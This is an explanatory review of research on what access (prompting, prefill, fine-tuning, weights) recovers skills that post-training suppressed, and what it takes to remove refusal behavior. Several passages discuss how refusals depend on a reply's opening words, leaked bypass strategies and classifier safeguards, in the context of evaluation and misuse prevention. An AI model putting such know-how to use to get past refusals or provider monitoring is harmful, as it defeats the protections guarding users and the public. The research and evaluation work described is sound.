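# What access it takes to recover suppressed skills and to remove safety behavior in language models

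## The claim and the kinds of access it depends on

A large language model acquires its abilities and its way of responding to users in separate stages of training. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains the base model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training then adjusts it toward the answers that human raters, or a model trained to imitate them, prefer. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

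Post-training can make a model worse at something it used to do. Sometimes the model still has the skill but no longer shows it by default, and the skill is then called a suppressed capability. Post-training also adds safety behavior, mainly the refusal of harmful requests, which limits what the model will do rather than what it can do. A common view is that recovering suppressed capabilities and removing safety behavior require different kinds of access. The strongest version is that anyone who can prompt the model can recover any suppressed capability with a better prompt, but only someone who can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or has its weights (the numbers that training sets) can remove its safety behavior.

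A user who has lost a skill in a new version would like the first half of the claim to be true, because rewording a request takes almost no effort. It matters more to an evaluator, who has to establish what a model can do before its release. Most current third-party evaluations typically have only black-box access, meaning the ability to send text and read replies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). If some skills return only under training, such tests will miss them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call these misses false negatives and warn that they lead developers to make worse release decisions. The second half of the claim matters to a provider who must stop misuse. Guarding the weights provides most of the protection if removing safety behavior requires access to them, but if a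 prompt is enough, the provider also has to monitor and control what users send and receive.

### The alignment tax

The "alignment tax" is the performance that a model loses in post-training. Its size varies widely with the training data and the task. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements on the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on one instruction-tuning dataset cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3, and training on another cut its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the same training caused a loss of 30 points on one task and 3.52 on another. The task with the larger loss was the one whose answer format had least in common with the wordy style that the training favored, though the paper does not claim to have proved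 that this was the cause.

A model can score lower on a skill without having lost it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for telling suppression from forgetting. If careful prompting or a few worked examples restore the skill, post-training has suppressed it. If the model has also become worse at predicting ordinary pretraining text, it has forgotten. Prompting can confirm that the model still has the skill, but a model that doesn't respond to prompting may still have it too.

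An experiment in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) shows that a failed prompt can wrongly suggest a model has lost a skill. Sheikh trained a 9-billion-parameter base model on its own correct solutions to competition mathematics, repeating a few hundred of them about eight times each. A comparison model trained on 4,480 different solutions, once each. Both solved about 95% of held-out problems. Twenty further updates on everyday instructions, at a deliberately high learning rate, reduced the first model's score to 59.3% but did not change the comparison model's. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the first model stopped early recovered 41% of its extra loss in accuracy, which was low enough to count as lost competence under a threshold Sheikh had set beforehand. Then five updates on new solved problems, 160 examples in all, closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on chat answers that showed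 the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked just as well, so the retraining had not simply taught the mathematics again.

### Four kinds of access

With prompt-only access, a user can change only the text sent to the model, including the instructions and any examples placed before the question, and the number of attempts. Most research on closed models uses only this kind of access. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which involved prompting, and a targeted search for papers that fine-tuned a closed model added only eight. Because every request runs on the provider's machines, the provider can read it, store it, pass it through a classifier safeguard (a separate system that blocks or reroutes harmful requests and replies), close the account or withdraw the model. According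 to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have a 30-day data retention requirement, and all requests to the retired Claude Opus 4.1 have returned an error since August 5, 2026. Users who developed prompts for Opus 4.1 can no longer run them on that model unless Anthropic grants them continued access, as it does for some researchers.

Some interfaces also let the caller write the opening of the reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes this feature, called prefill, for older Claude models, where it helps, for example, to force output into a fixed data format. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation of a software library that connects to many providers, lists DeepSeek and Mistral as supporting it too. Prefill matters for both safety and skills. Refusals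 can depend on the first words of a reply, and all of Sheikh's scores above depended on prefill because the test procedure opened the reasoning block for the model. When the models had to start their own answers after the harsh instruction stage, none opened the block, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer.

An interface may also report the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. An evaluator can then see that a suppressed answer was almost as probable as the one the model gave, which a few sampled replies might never show. Charnock and colleagues note that providers have a commercial reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture. At this level of access, the provider still sees every request and can withdraw a feature from the next model. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus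 4.6 without prefill on February 5, 2026.

A fine-tuning service lets a customer change the model indirectly. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that copy. Miller and colleagues examined OpenAI's service, which accepted a file of at most 512 megabytes and a few settings, and returned a few training metrics. Customers could not inspect the model's internals or use their own training method. Because the provider holds the training file and hosts the resulting model, it can screen both. It can also withdraw access, as OpenAI did on May 7, 2026, when it closed its self-serve platform to organizations new to fine-tuning.

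Anyone who downloads a model's weights can write the start of any reply, read every output probability, train the model by any method and edit its internal computations while it runs. Miller and colleagues point out that no outside organization can limit or oversee this use unless the user chooses to run the model on someone else's servers. A license may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot watch for breaches on private hardware or recall files that people have already copied. Most of the open models in that study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and would probably run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster.

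An evaluator can do nearly as much without a copy of the model's weights as with one. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders work with a model's activations (its internal states) and gradients (its training signals) while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can still log what the outsiders do and end their access.

### Measuring how much comes back

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show a skill it has. The recovery share, R, measures how much of the hidden performance a given method brings out:

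R = (elicited score − suppressed score) / (reference score − suppressed score)

In an invented example, a model scored 80 on a translation test before a round of post-training and scores 50 after it. A better prompt raises the score to 62, so R = (62 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.4. Fine-tuning on a few hundred translations raises it to 77, so R = 27 / 30 = 0.9. R is 0 if a method leaves the score unchanged and 1 if it restores the old score. It is negative if the method lowers the score further, and above 1 if the method raises the score past its old level.

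R depends on the reference score. If the evaluator in this example used a specialist translation model that scores 90 as the reference, the same prompt would have an R of 0.3. R is also unstable when the gap between the suppressed and reference scores is small. If the gap is only two points, one point of noise changes R by 0.5. If nobody knows how well the model would do with nothing suppressed, there is no reference score, so R can't be calculated and only the raw results are available.

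Fine-tuning results are also harder to interpret because fine-tuning can teach new skills as well as recover suppressed ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behavior more likely from training that widens the set of behaviors a model can reach, and argues that supervised examples can do either. A high R after long training on the tested skill may therefore include new learning. Sheikh's retraining on format alone is a good control for this, and results from studies without such a control are less certain.

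### Three distinctions

A prompt affects only one reply or conversation, so the user has to send it again next time, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself and affects every later request without special wording. On a hosted service, the change lasts only as long as the provider keeps the altered copy running. With downloaded weights, it lasts indefinitely, and whoever made it can share the altered model with people who could not have produced it.

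Finding a method can also take more access than using it. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or inspect its classifiers may discover a weakness that anyone who can prompt the model can then exploit, which is why Charnock and colleagues count leaked bypass strategies among the risks of extensive access. Large numbers of ordinary users also find, by trial and error, weaknesses that a specialist would have looked for in the weights. A report that some attack "needs only a prompt" is therefore incomplete without an account of how its designers arrived at the prompt.

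The last distinction, between suppression that a provider defends and suppression that nobody defends, matters most for judging the claim. When post-training makes a model worse at arithmetic, the provider isn't trying to keep it that way, so a prompt that restores the arithmetic keeps working for as long as the model is available. If a prompt defeats refusals, the provider will want to fix that, and can train against the prompt, add a classifier or suspend the accounts that use it. A comparison of the two on a hosted model is therefore between an undefended skill and a defended behavior, and any difference in difficulty may come from the defense rather than from anything inside the model. Evaluators can sometimes separate these explanations. Charnock and colleagues list both models without harmlessness training and the option of switching classifiers off under black-box access, so two people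 who both have black-box access can face very different obstacles.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The older expectation was that skills and safety behavior would be about equally easy to switch on or off. It grew out of a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who trained a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable assistant, LIMA, with about 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people.

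For direct evidence, Lin and colleagues took answers from a post-trained model and checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 examples comparing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or words used in warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models differed most near the start of a reply.

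If so little separates the two models, a prompt might supply the difference. The team's method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question to a base model. The prompt contains a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and three sample exchanges written in an assistant's style. In one sample, the user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the assistant responds with sympathy, ethical objections and constructive suggestions instead of a flat refusal. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

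| Base model | Plain template: helpfulness / safety | URIAL, three examples: helpfulness / safety | Post-trained version: helpfulness / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 3.05 / 1.57 | 4.22 / 4.29 | 4.10 / 5.00 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.70 / 1.50 | 4.72 / 4.96 | 4.50 / 5.00 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not reported | 4.57 / 4.92 | 4.36 / 4.75 |

On the smaller Llama model, the safety scores give a recovery share of 0.79 relative to the chat version. A longer prompt with eight examples raised the safety score to 4.97, a share of 0.99, but somewhat reduced helpfulness. On the larger Llama model, the general description and a single example about renewable energy were enough for a safety score of 4.88. The same short prompt made the model both helpful and cautious. It was reasonable to conclude that both behaviors were shallow changes to the base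 model, and that prompting could remove either one as well as add it.

The experiment tested only the first of those steps. URIAL added safety behavior to base models, which had no earlier training that opposed it, and the 200 harmful requests were a fixed list, with no attacker rewording them after each refusal. Developing the method also took more access than applying it. The token comparison behind it required probabilities from both models, while using the finished prompt requires only a text interface to a base model. Lin and colleagues wrote that skills such as coding, mathematics and acting as interactive agents may still need training.

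Later work has made the hypothesis more precise and reduced the gains attributed to prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model's weights. Such a program can include a prompt, a small training set or a file of weight changes, so all three can be compared in bits. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program, given a pretrained model. In the paper's tests, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics, while none of the three base models tested had exceeded 29.6% unaided. But prompts in the style of URIAL brought only modest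 gains, and programs that trained the model on stored examples scored higher but were longer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed about 5 million bits (some 600 kilobytes) to reach its best mathematics score. For the post-trained version, whose post-training data included material for the same test, extra length made little difference beyond 10,000 bits. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

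On this account, whether a prompt is enough depends on how much information the model still lacks, which can vary between skills in the same model. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds support for the hypothesis in how models represent a text, but in some models, including Gemma 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model produces its answer. A model can therefore still represent what it needs for a task but have less of it available when it answers.

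## GPT-5 and other chat models: skills that return on instruction

People who tell a chatbot about a bereavement or a quarrel often want it to listen rather than solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 usually did, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, tended to acknowledge the feeling and then list things to try. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, measured this change and found that adding one instruction reversed it, although the size of the recovery depends heavily on who grades the replies.

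### Holding back advice

In each of the test's 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 played a person seeking support, such as a shop owner whose friend had leaked that he might sell the business, and the model under test replied three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded each transcript twice for restraint in giving advice, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the two grades. Models scored low for pushing solutions on someone who was clearly venting, and high for withholding unrequested advice or offering it gently after a real acknowledgment.

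Each model responded to the scenarios under two system prompts (instructions that a developer places before the conversation). The default prompt was to respond as a thoughtful friend would. The other added instructions to reflect and validate the person's feelings, and not to give advice unless asked.

| Model | Default score | Score with the instruction | Gain on paired scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
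| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 8.33 | 4.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 9.02 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 5.91 | 9.32 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.53 | 9.63 | 2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.63 | 9.58 | 0.95 |
| GLM-5 | 8.70 | 9.70 | 1.00 |

With GPT-4.1's default as the reference score, GPT-5's recovery share is

R = (9.32 − 5.91) / (8.27 − 5.91) = 3.41 / 2.36 ≈ 1.44

GPT-5's gain was measured on 26 scenarios and GPT-4.1's scores on 30, so the two sets differ slightly. In the paper's matched comparison, on 26 scenarios with valid results for both models, GPT-5's default score was 2.44 points below GPT-4.1's (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The gain of 3.46 is 1.42 times that drop, so the mismatch hardly matters.

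R is measured against GPT-4.1's default score, which was lower than the model could reach, so an R above 1 does not mean that GPT-5 recovered more skill than it had lost. Under the same instruction, GPT-4.1 scored 9.02. Using that score as the reference lowers R to 3.41 / 3.11, or about 1.10. The two instructed models scored nearly the same, and both were close to the top of the scale.

All nine models in the test scored higher with the instruction. GPT-4o gained the most, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a weak default with much room to improve, not to a lost ability. A large gain therefore shows only that a model can do better than its default. Arguing that something suppressed the skill in GPT-5 also requires comparing it with GPT-4.1. Among 26 pairs of successive models from the same developer, this was the only pair in which restraint fell by more than a point. The next-largest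 drop was 0.47.

The choice of judge affects the measured gain more than the choice of reference does. When GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 regraded the same conversations, the gains were 1.67 and 1.50 points, less than half the gain under Sonnet's grades. All three judges gave the instructed replies between 9.3 and 10, but Sonnet gave the default replies 5.91 while the other two gave them between 8.1 and 8.5. Under those two judges' grades, GPT-5 could have trailed GPT-4.1 by at most 1.9 points out of 10 by default, so the shares of 1.4 hold only for Sonnet's grades. No human raters have checked the grades using the same scoring rules. On a separate set of real support conversations, the model judges' scores correlated only moderately (about 0.40) with the participants' own ratings.

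A cruder measure that needs no judge gave a result in the same direction. The researchers counted replies containing phrases typical of unrequested advice, such as "have you tried". These phrases appeared in 34.8% of GPT-5's turns and 18.3% of GPT-4.1's.

Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 has a latent ability to hold back, which its default behavior suppresses and a prompt can recover. In the main text they call this suppression "training-induced", but in an appendix they decline to make the causal claim, because nobody can test it without access to OpenAI's training. They hypothesize instead that training that rewards helpful answers may have gone too far, so that the model solves problems when it should listen. The evidence supports the more cautious wording in the appendix.

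How the user makes the request may also matter. In one conversation under the default prompt, the shop owner remarked in his second message that he didn't need "a huddle script", but GPT-5's third and last reply still contained three bulleted suggestions. Sonnet gave GPT-5 a 4 for that conversation and GPT-4.1 a 9. The researchers picked the example for its large gap, so it can't show how often GPT-5 ignored such remarks. But it suggests that GPT-5 can ignore a wish mentioned in passing even though it follows a standing instruction.

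Extra computation did not replace the instruction. Huang and colleagues switched the reasoning mode on and off in 11 other models, including GPT-5.4, and restraint changed by an average of 0.17 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Restraint improved more with OpenAI's later release. On matched scenarios, GPT-5.4's default restraint was 1.71 points above GPT-5's but still 0.65 below GPT-4.1's. Users of GPT-5 had to keep the instruction in place to get the same benefit.

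### Caution about causes

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports a similar recovery of caution about causal claims, which four models tended to drop in favor of a more helpful-sounding answer. A prompt asking the models to correct themselves restored much of this caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the least, going from cautious in 6.7% of cases before the prompt to 73.3% after it. With full caution as the reference, R = (73.3 − 6.7) / (100 − 6.7) ≈ 0.71. The other three models recovered at least 91.8%.

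The experiment does not establish which of several possible reasons explains Gemini's lower figure. Gemini started with the lowest level of caution, so it may have had more to regain. It may interpret the Japanese prompt differently from the other models. Or Google's training may give more weight to helpfulness, so that Gemini needs a stronger prompt.

Gemini's R of 0.71 also uses perfect caution as its reference, rather than an earlier model's behavior as for GPT-5, so it doesn't measure what Gemini lost between versions. More caution is an improvement only where the evidence for a cause is weak. A prompt that made a model hedge everything would raise the same percentage without improving its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

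### Why chat models repeat themselves

Variety differs from other skills because its absence shows only across several replies. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) prints eight replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to a request for the name of a US national park, and all eight are Yellowstone. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse" and had documented it in post-trained models by 2023.

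One common explanation lies in the mathematics of preference training. The training typically maximizes a reward, which stands in for human preferences, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If y is a possible reply, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

In an invented example, two jokes are equally probable before training, raters slightly prefer the first, giving it a reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. After training, the first joke is exp(5), or about 148, times as probable as the second. The model can still produce the second joke, but does so less than 1% of the time. A consistent bias in the training data toward the same sort of answer can add to this effect.

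Raising the temperature setting flattens the probabilities the model uses to pick each token, which makes the second joke more likely again. It also makes bad continuations more likely and can't restore the original proportions between good answers. The user can instead change the request in the prompt.

### Asking for several answers at once

In 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called Verbalized Sampling. The prompt asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. The most probable reply to "name a national park" is Yellowstone, but a reply that lists four parks has to include three others.

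Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 40 questions with many valid answers. They collected 128 answers per question, either one at a time or in 32 replies of four answers each, and measured coverage, the share of the valid answers that appeared at least once. Verbalized Sampling raised coverage from 20.4% to 36.5% for Llama 3.1, from 8.6% to 24.8% for Qwen 2.5 and from 9.6% to 19.2% for Gemma 2. Accuracy fell a little. For example, the share of Gemma 2's answers that were valid fell from 99.4% to 92.6%.

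It isn't clear how much the probabilities contribute to the benefit of Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a plainer prompt that told 18 open-weight models to list as many valid answers as possible. This produced a more varied set than asking for only one or two answers per reply. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate conversations. This alone could account for most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling. Testing that would require making the same four-answer request with and without the probabilities, which the 40-question test did not do.

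For questions with a short list of correct answers, the plain request recovered nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues tested 23 such questions, including one asking for a random country in North America. The best model found 96.9% of the answers, and picking a model at random for each question gave an average of 92.7%. The best model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the model that kept answering Yellowstone. The two studies used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result fits the view that such models can produce many more answers than they usually give.

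Open-ended requests were harder. Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 of them, scoring each set of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best of the 18 models for each request, with the results already known, would have scored 33.0%. So the prompt did not get any one model to produce all the variety that the group could.

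On the test portion of those requests, the best single model gave more distinct answers than a randomly chosen model (an average of 42.6 out of 50, against 27.8), but their average quality was lower (3.0 against 3.7). Liu and colleagues did not compare the models with their pretrained versions, so there is no reference score for calculating R.

Asking for a list also solves only part of the problem. It helps a writer who wants 20 plot ideas, but if thousands of people each ask a chatbot for one story, their replies all come from the same narrow range unless the service itself requests a list and picks from it at random.

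### Restoring layers from the pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues went further and edited the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model have the same arrangement of layers. In one continuous block of layers, the researchers replaced the post-trained weights with the pretrained ones. They did no further training, so the edited model's extra variety can't have come from new learning, as a fine-tuned model's could.

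To choose the block, they used 40 simple prompts, such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 5. For each possible block, they measured how much probability the edited model gave to valid answers and how evenly it spread that probability among them. Among the blocks that kept at least 90% of the post-trained model's probability on valid answers, they picked the one with the most even spread. The search took between half an hour and an hour per model on a single graphics processor. In Llama, the search selected six layers near the middle.

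Coverage on the 40 questions then compares as follows:

| Model | One answer at a time | Verbalized Sampling | Restored layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20.4% | 36.5% | 46.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.6% | 24.8% | 22.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 9.6% | 19.2% | 30.7% | 36.3% |

Restoring layers beat the Verbalized Sampling prompt on Llama and Gemma but not on Qwen, and combining the two beat either method alone on all three. At a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1, the models with restored layers covered 61.7%, 40.8% and 50.6% of the answers, compared with 32.9%, 12.3% and 16.7% for the unedited models. For Qwen and Gemma, this was more than the combination achieved. Prompting therefore recovered some of the missing variety, but in at least two of the three models much of it was still missing.

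The effect depended on which layers were restored. Restoring the first six layers of Llama instead of the middle six left coverage at 20.1%, and restoring the last six raised it only to 27.4% and made more answers invalid. In poems, stories and jokes, restoring the chosen blocks increased variety by 42.5% on average, while a model judge's quality scores fell by 2.1%.

The extra variety even helped with arithmetic. For each model, the researchers picked 100 grade-school problems that the post-trained version got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. Within 64 attempts, the post-trained Gemma solved 26.3% of its problems and the edited one solved 84.2%. Choosing problems that the post-trained version fails favors any altered model, which explains part of the difference. But a Gemma made by averaging all the pretrained and post-trained weights had the same advantage and solved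 only 44.2%.

All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the edit works on much larger ones. The edit also requires the weights of both versions, so no outsider could try it on GPT-5. It makes a lasting change without adding computation to each reply, whereas a prompt that asks for lists makes every request longer. None of the tasks tested refusals, so it is unknown how much safety training was removed along with the repetition when the layers were restored.

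### Why these skills come back easily

These tests only prompted models to do things that developers are happy for them to do. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and "listen, don't advise" is an ordinary instruction. Nobody trained GPT-5 to keep giving advice when told to stop, and no classifier blocks a request for 50 jokes. If OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for offering solutions whatever the user said, the same instruction might have failed, even if the model had the same underlying skill. Providers do defend refusals, so the success of these prompts is poor evidence about how hard it is to get past one.

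GPT-5's loss of restraint was harder to notice than to reverse. Restraint fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but the average of the nine qualities that Huang and colleagues graded fell by only 0.32, because the loss was largely confined to restraint and gains in other qualities partly offset it. A company that chose a model by its average score would have had no reason to write the instruction. Once the researchers had identified the problem, they could describe the behavior they wanted in plain words, and the model could already produce it. Some other skills do not return when a user simply asks for them, even though nobody is trying to block access to them.

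## Skills that instructions do not bring back

GPT-5 held back its advice once the prompt asked it to, but some models fail to use a skill even when the prompt asks for it directly. One example is Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight model that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, a general model that can call tools, meaning it can write structured requests, such as search queries, for other software to carry out. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the specialized model had almost completely stopped calling tools, and that telling it to use them did not help.

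### Tool calls in Goedel Prover

Goedel Prover's developers trained Qwen3-32B on 1.79 million examples of formal mathematics, then used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) on Lean problems. Chung and colleagues mainly studied the version from before the reinforcement learning. They gave it Lean problems, described a tool for searching Lean's library of proved theorems, and instructed it to use the tool. They counted a problem as a success if any of several attempts contained a valid call to the tool. The success rate was 0%.

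The loss extended beyond mathematics. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model correctly calls the functions it is given, such as a weather service or a database. On the main part of this test, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% and Goedel Prover scored 4.6%.

To retrain Goedel Prover, the researchers needed examples that combined searching with correct proofs. Goedel Prover wrote good proofs but never searched, while Qwen3-32B searched well but only about 0.4% of its proofs passed Lean's checks. So the researchers had Qwen3-32B do the searching and Goedel Prover write the final proof, and kept the examples whose proofs passed the checks and used a theorem from the search. About 250,000 problems yielded 18,000 such examples. The researchers picked 100 of these, favoring varied searches and proofs that used more of the search results, and trained Goedel Prover on them for 128 passes,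 or about 50 updates.

| Model | Correct function calls | Correctly makes no call when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| Goedel Prover | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| Goedel Prover, 100 examples | 83.8% | 21.7% |
| Goedel Prover, 1,000 examples | 83.5% | 36.3% |
| Goedel Prover, 18,000 examples | 80.2% | 49.2% |

With Qwen3-32B as the reference, the recovery share for 100 examples is

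R = (83.8 − 4.6) / (89.4 − 4.6) = 79.2 / 84.8 ≈ 0.93

The retrained model reached 94% of the base model's score, but it called tools far too readily. When none of the available functions suited the request, it correctly made no call only 21.7% of the time. (The untreated model scored 95.8%, but only because it hardly called anything.) Chung and colleagues think this is probably because every training example contained a search, so the model learned to call a tool whenever one was available. Training on 120,000 examples raised the rate from 21.7% to 67.1%, still below the base model's 80%. The recovery share of 0.93 therefore covers only the ability to make a call, not the ability to decide whether one is needed.

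The recovered skill was useful in mathematics too. On ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate problems, the model solved 48 within 32 attempts, up from 40. In 36 of those 48, the proof used at least one theorem that the model had never named when working without search. On an easier set of competition problems, its score fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

An evaluator who could only prompt Goedel Prover would have recorded that it can't use tools, yet anyone with its weights and 100 suitable examples could have trained it to call them nearly as well as Qwen3-32B. A direct instruction failed to bring the skill back, but the researchers did not test worked examples in the prompt, which might have recovered some of it.

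### Suppressed or erased

Chung and colleagues conclude that the specialized training suppressed tool calling rather than erasing it. Training on 100 examples restored the skill as well as training on 18,000 did, and they argue that a lost skill would have returned steadily as examples were added. Training on a single mathematical search tool also carried over to weather services and databases, which they would not expect if the model had lost the skill. When they blended the weights of Goedel Prover and Qwen3-32B in different proportions, some blends that could not yet call tools still mentioned them in their answers, which the researchers take as a sign that some knowledge remained.

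The carry-over to other tools is the most convincing of these arguments, because 100 theorem searches contain almost nothing about how to query a weather service. It is still a little weaker than Chung and colleagues suggest, because the training and test formats overlap. They describe the format as XML in training and JSON in the general test, but the system prompt in their appendix specifies a JSON object inside XML tags.

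The other two arguments are weaker. The researchers repeated the smaller sets more often to keep the total amount of training roughly equal, so the result shows that the model needed few different examples, but not that it needed little training. The blended models contained some of Qwen3-32B's weights, so their mentions of tools may have come from those weights. A stronger test would train a similar model that had never called tools on the same 100 examples and measure how quickly it learned. Suppression is still the more likely explanation, but without such a control it is hard to say how much of the 0.93 is due to new learning.

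Blending also failed as a remedy. As the share of Qwen3-32B's weights rose, tool calls returned but the proofs got worse.

### Reasoning that stops partway

Sheikh's experiment with repeated mathematics solutions includes the kind of control that the Goedel Prover study lacks. The experiment also shows that a model can lose the habit of starting to reason, the habit of carrying the reasoning through, or both.

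After the harsh stage of instruction training, none of the models started reasoning on their own. When prefill was used to open the reasoning block, the comparison model still solved 94.7% of the problems, so it had only stopped starting to reason by itself. Restoring the skill required no retraining, but it did require prefill, which prompt-only access does not include.

The model trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3% accuracy even with the block opened. After a different stage of twenty updates on short puzzles with answers but no reasoning, its accuracy was 22.5%. About half of its replies then ended within 100 tokens, and 40% contained no final answer in the required form. The comparison model again kept its accuracy.

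Both stages were stress tests. One ordinary pass over 8,544 instructions, at a third of the learning rate, reduced the same model's score from 95.4% to 86.0%. Across runs with four different sets of repeated solutions, the extra loss after the harsh instruction stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

Adding "Wait" whenever the damaged model stopped early or gave no final answer recovered 41% of the extra loss after instruction training, but only 6.5% after bare-answer training. After bare-answer training, the model wrote much more, often until it reached the token limit, but found few additional answers. Adding "Wait" only when the final answer was missing recovered more of the extra loss after bare-answer training (about 21%) and less after instruction training (about 27%). Even this method needs more than prompt-only access, because someone has to remove the end of the model's reply and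 make the model continue from there. Sheikh did not test reworded instructions or worked examples in the prompt.

Retraining on new solved problems worked much faster. Each update used 32 examples. The table gives the share of test problems solved, with the reasoning block opened throughout. Two of the four models had trained on repeated solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, rather than on their own.

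| Repeated solutions from | Damaging stage | Before retraining | 1 update | 2 updates | 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Instructions | 59.3% | 84.7% | 90.3% | 93.9% |
| The model itself | Bare answers | 22.5% | 51.0% | 79.5% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Instructions | 33.7% | 76.4% | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare answers | 1.1% | 21.6% | 70.5% | 91.5% |

A single update gave a recovery share of 0.72 in the first row, well above the 0.41 from "Wait". Retraining the comparison model in the same way changed its score by at most 0.6 points, so the new problems did not simply make every model better at the test.

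Sheikh preregistered the design of these tests, the predictions and the meaning of each possible result before collecting any data. Under the rule for "Wait", the competence counted as lost if at least half of the extra loss remained, as it did after both stages. Under the rule for retraining, the reasoning counted as suppressed by the later stage rather than lost if five updates closed three-quarters of the gap. They closed at least 96% of it in all four models. The two rules led to opposite conclusions, and Sheikh accepts the one from retraining.

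Sheikh had also claimed that the model lost more than a habit, but agreed in advance to drop the claim if training on the format of reasoning alone closed half the gap. That training closed 98% of the gap after the instruction stage and 97% after the bare-answer stage, so Sheikh dropped it.

All the training in this experiment changed a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. Some recovery was therefore always possible in principle, and damage from training that changes every weight might take longer to repair. The skill that recovered quickly was also one the base model already had. Sheikh separately taught models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a tight token limit, which the base model almost never managed. The harsh instruction stage cut even the comparison model's score on this task from 66.3% to 0.4%, and nobody tested whether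 a few updates would bring that skill back.

### Predicting ordinary text

An older result suggests that some lost skills are hard to recover even with retraining. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with preference-trained versions on next-token prediction, the task used in pretraining. The preference-trained versions predicted worse on web pages, scientific papers and news, and even on the kind of chat transcripts used in post-training.

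The researchers then trained both the base models and the preference-trained models further on text of the same type as each test. The preference-trained models remained worse. This is a demanding comparison, because the extra training could improve the base models too, and the preference-trained models would then have to improve more to catch up.

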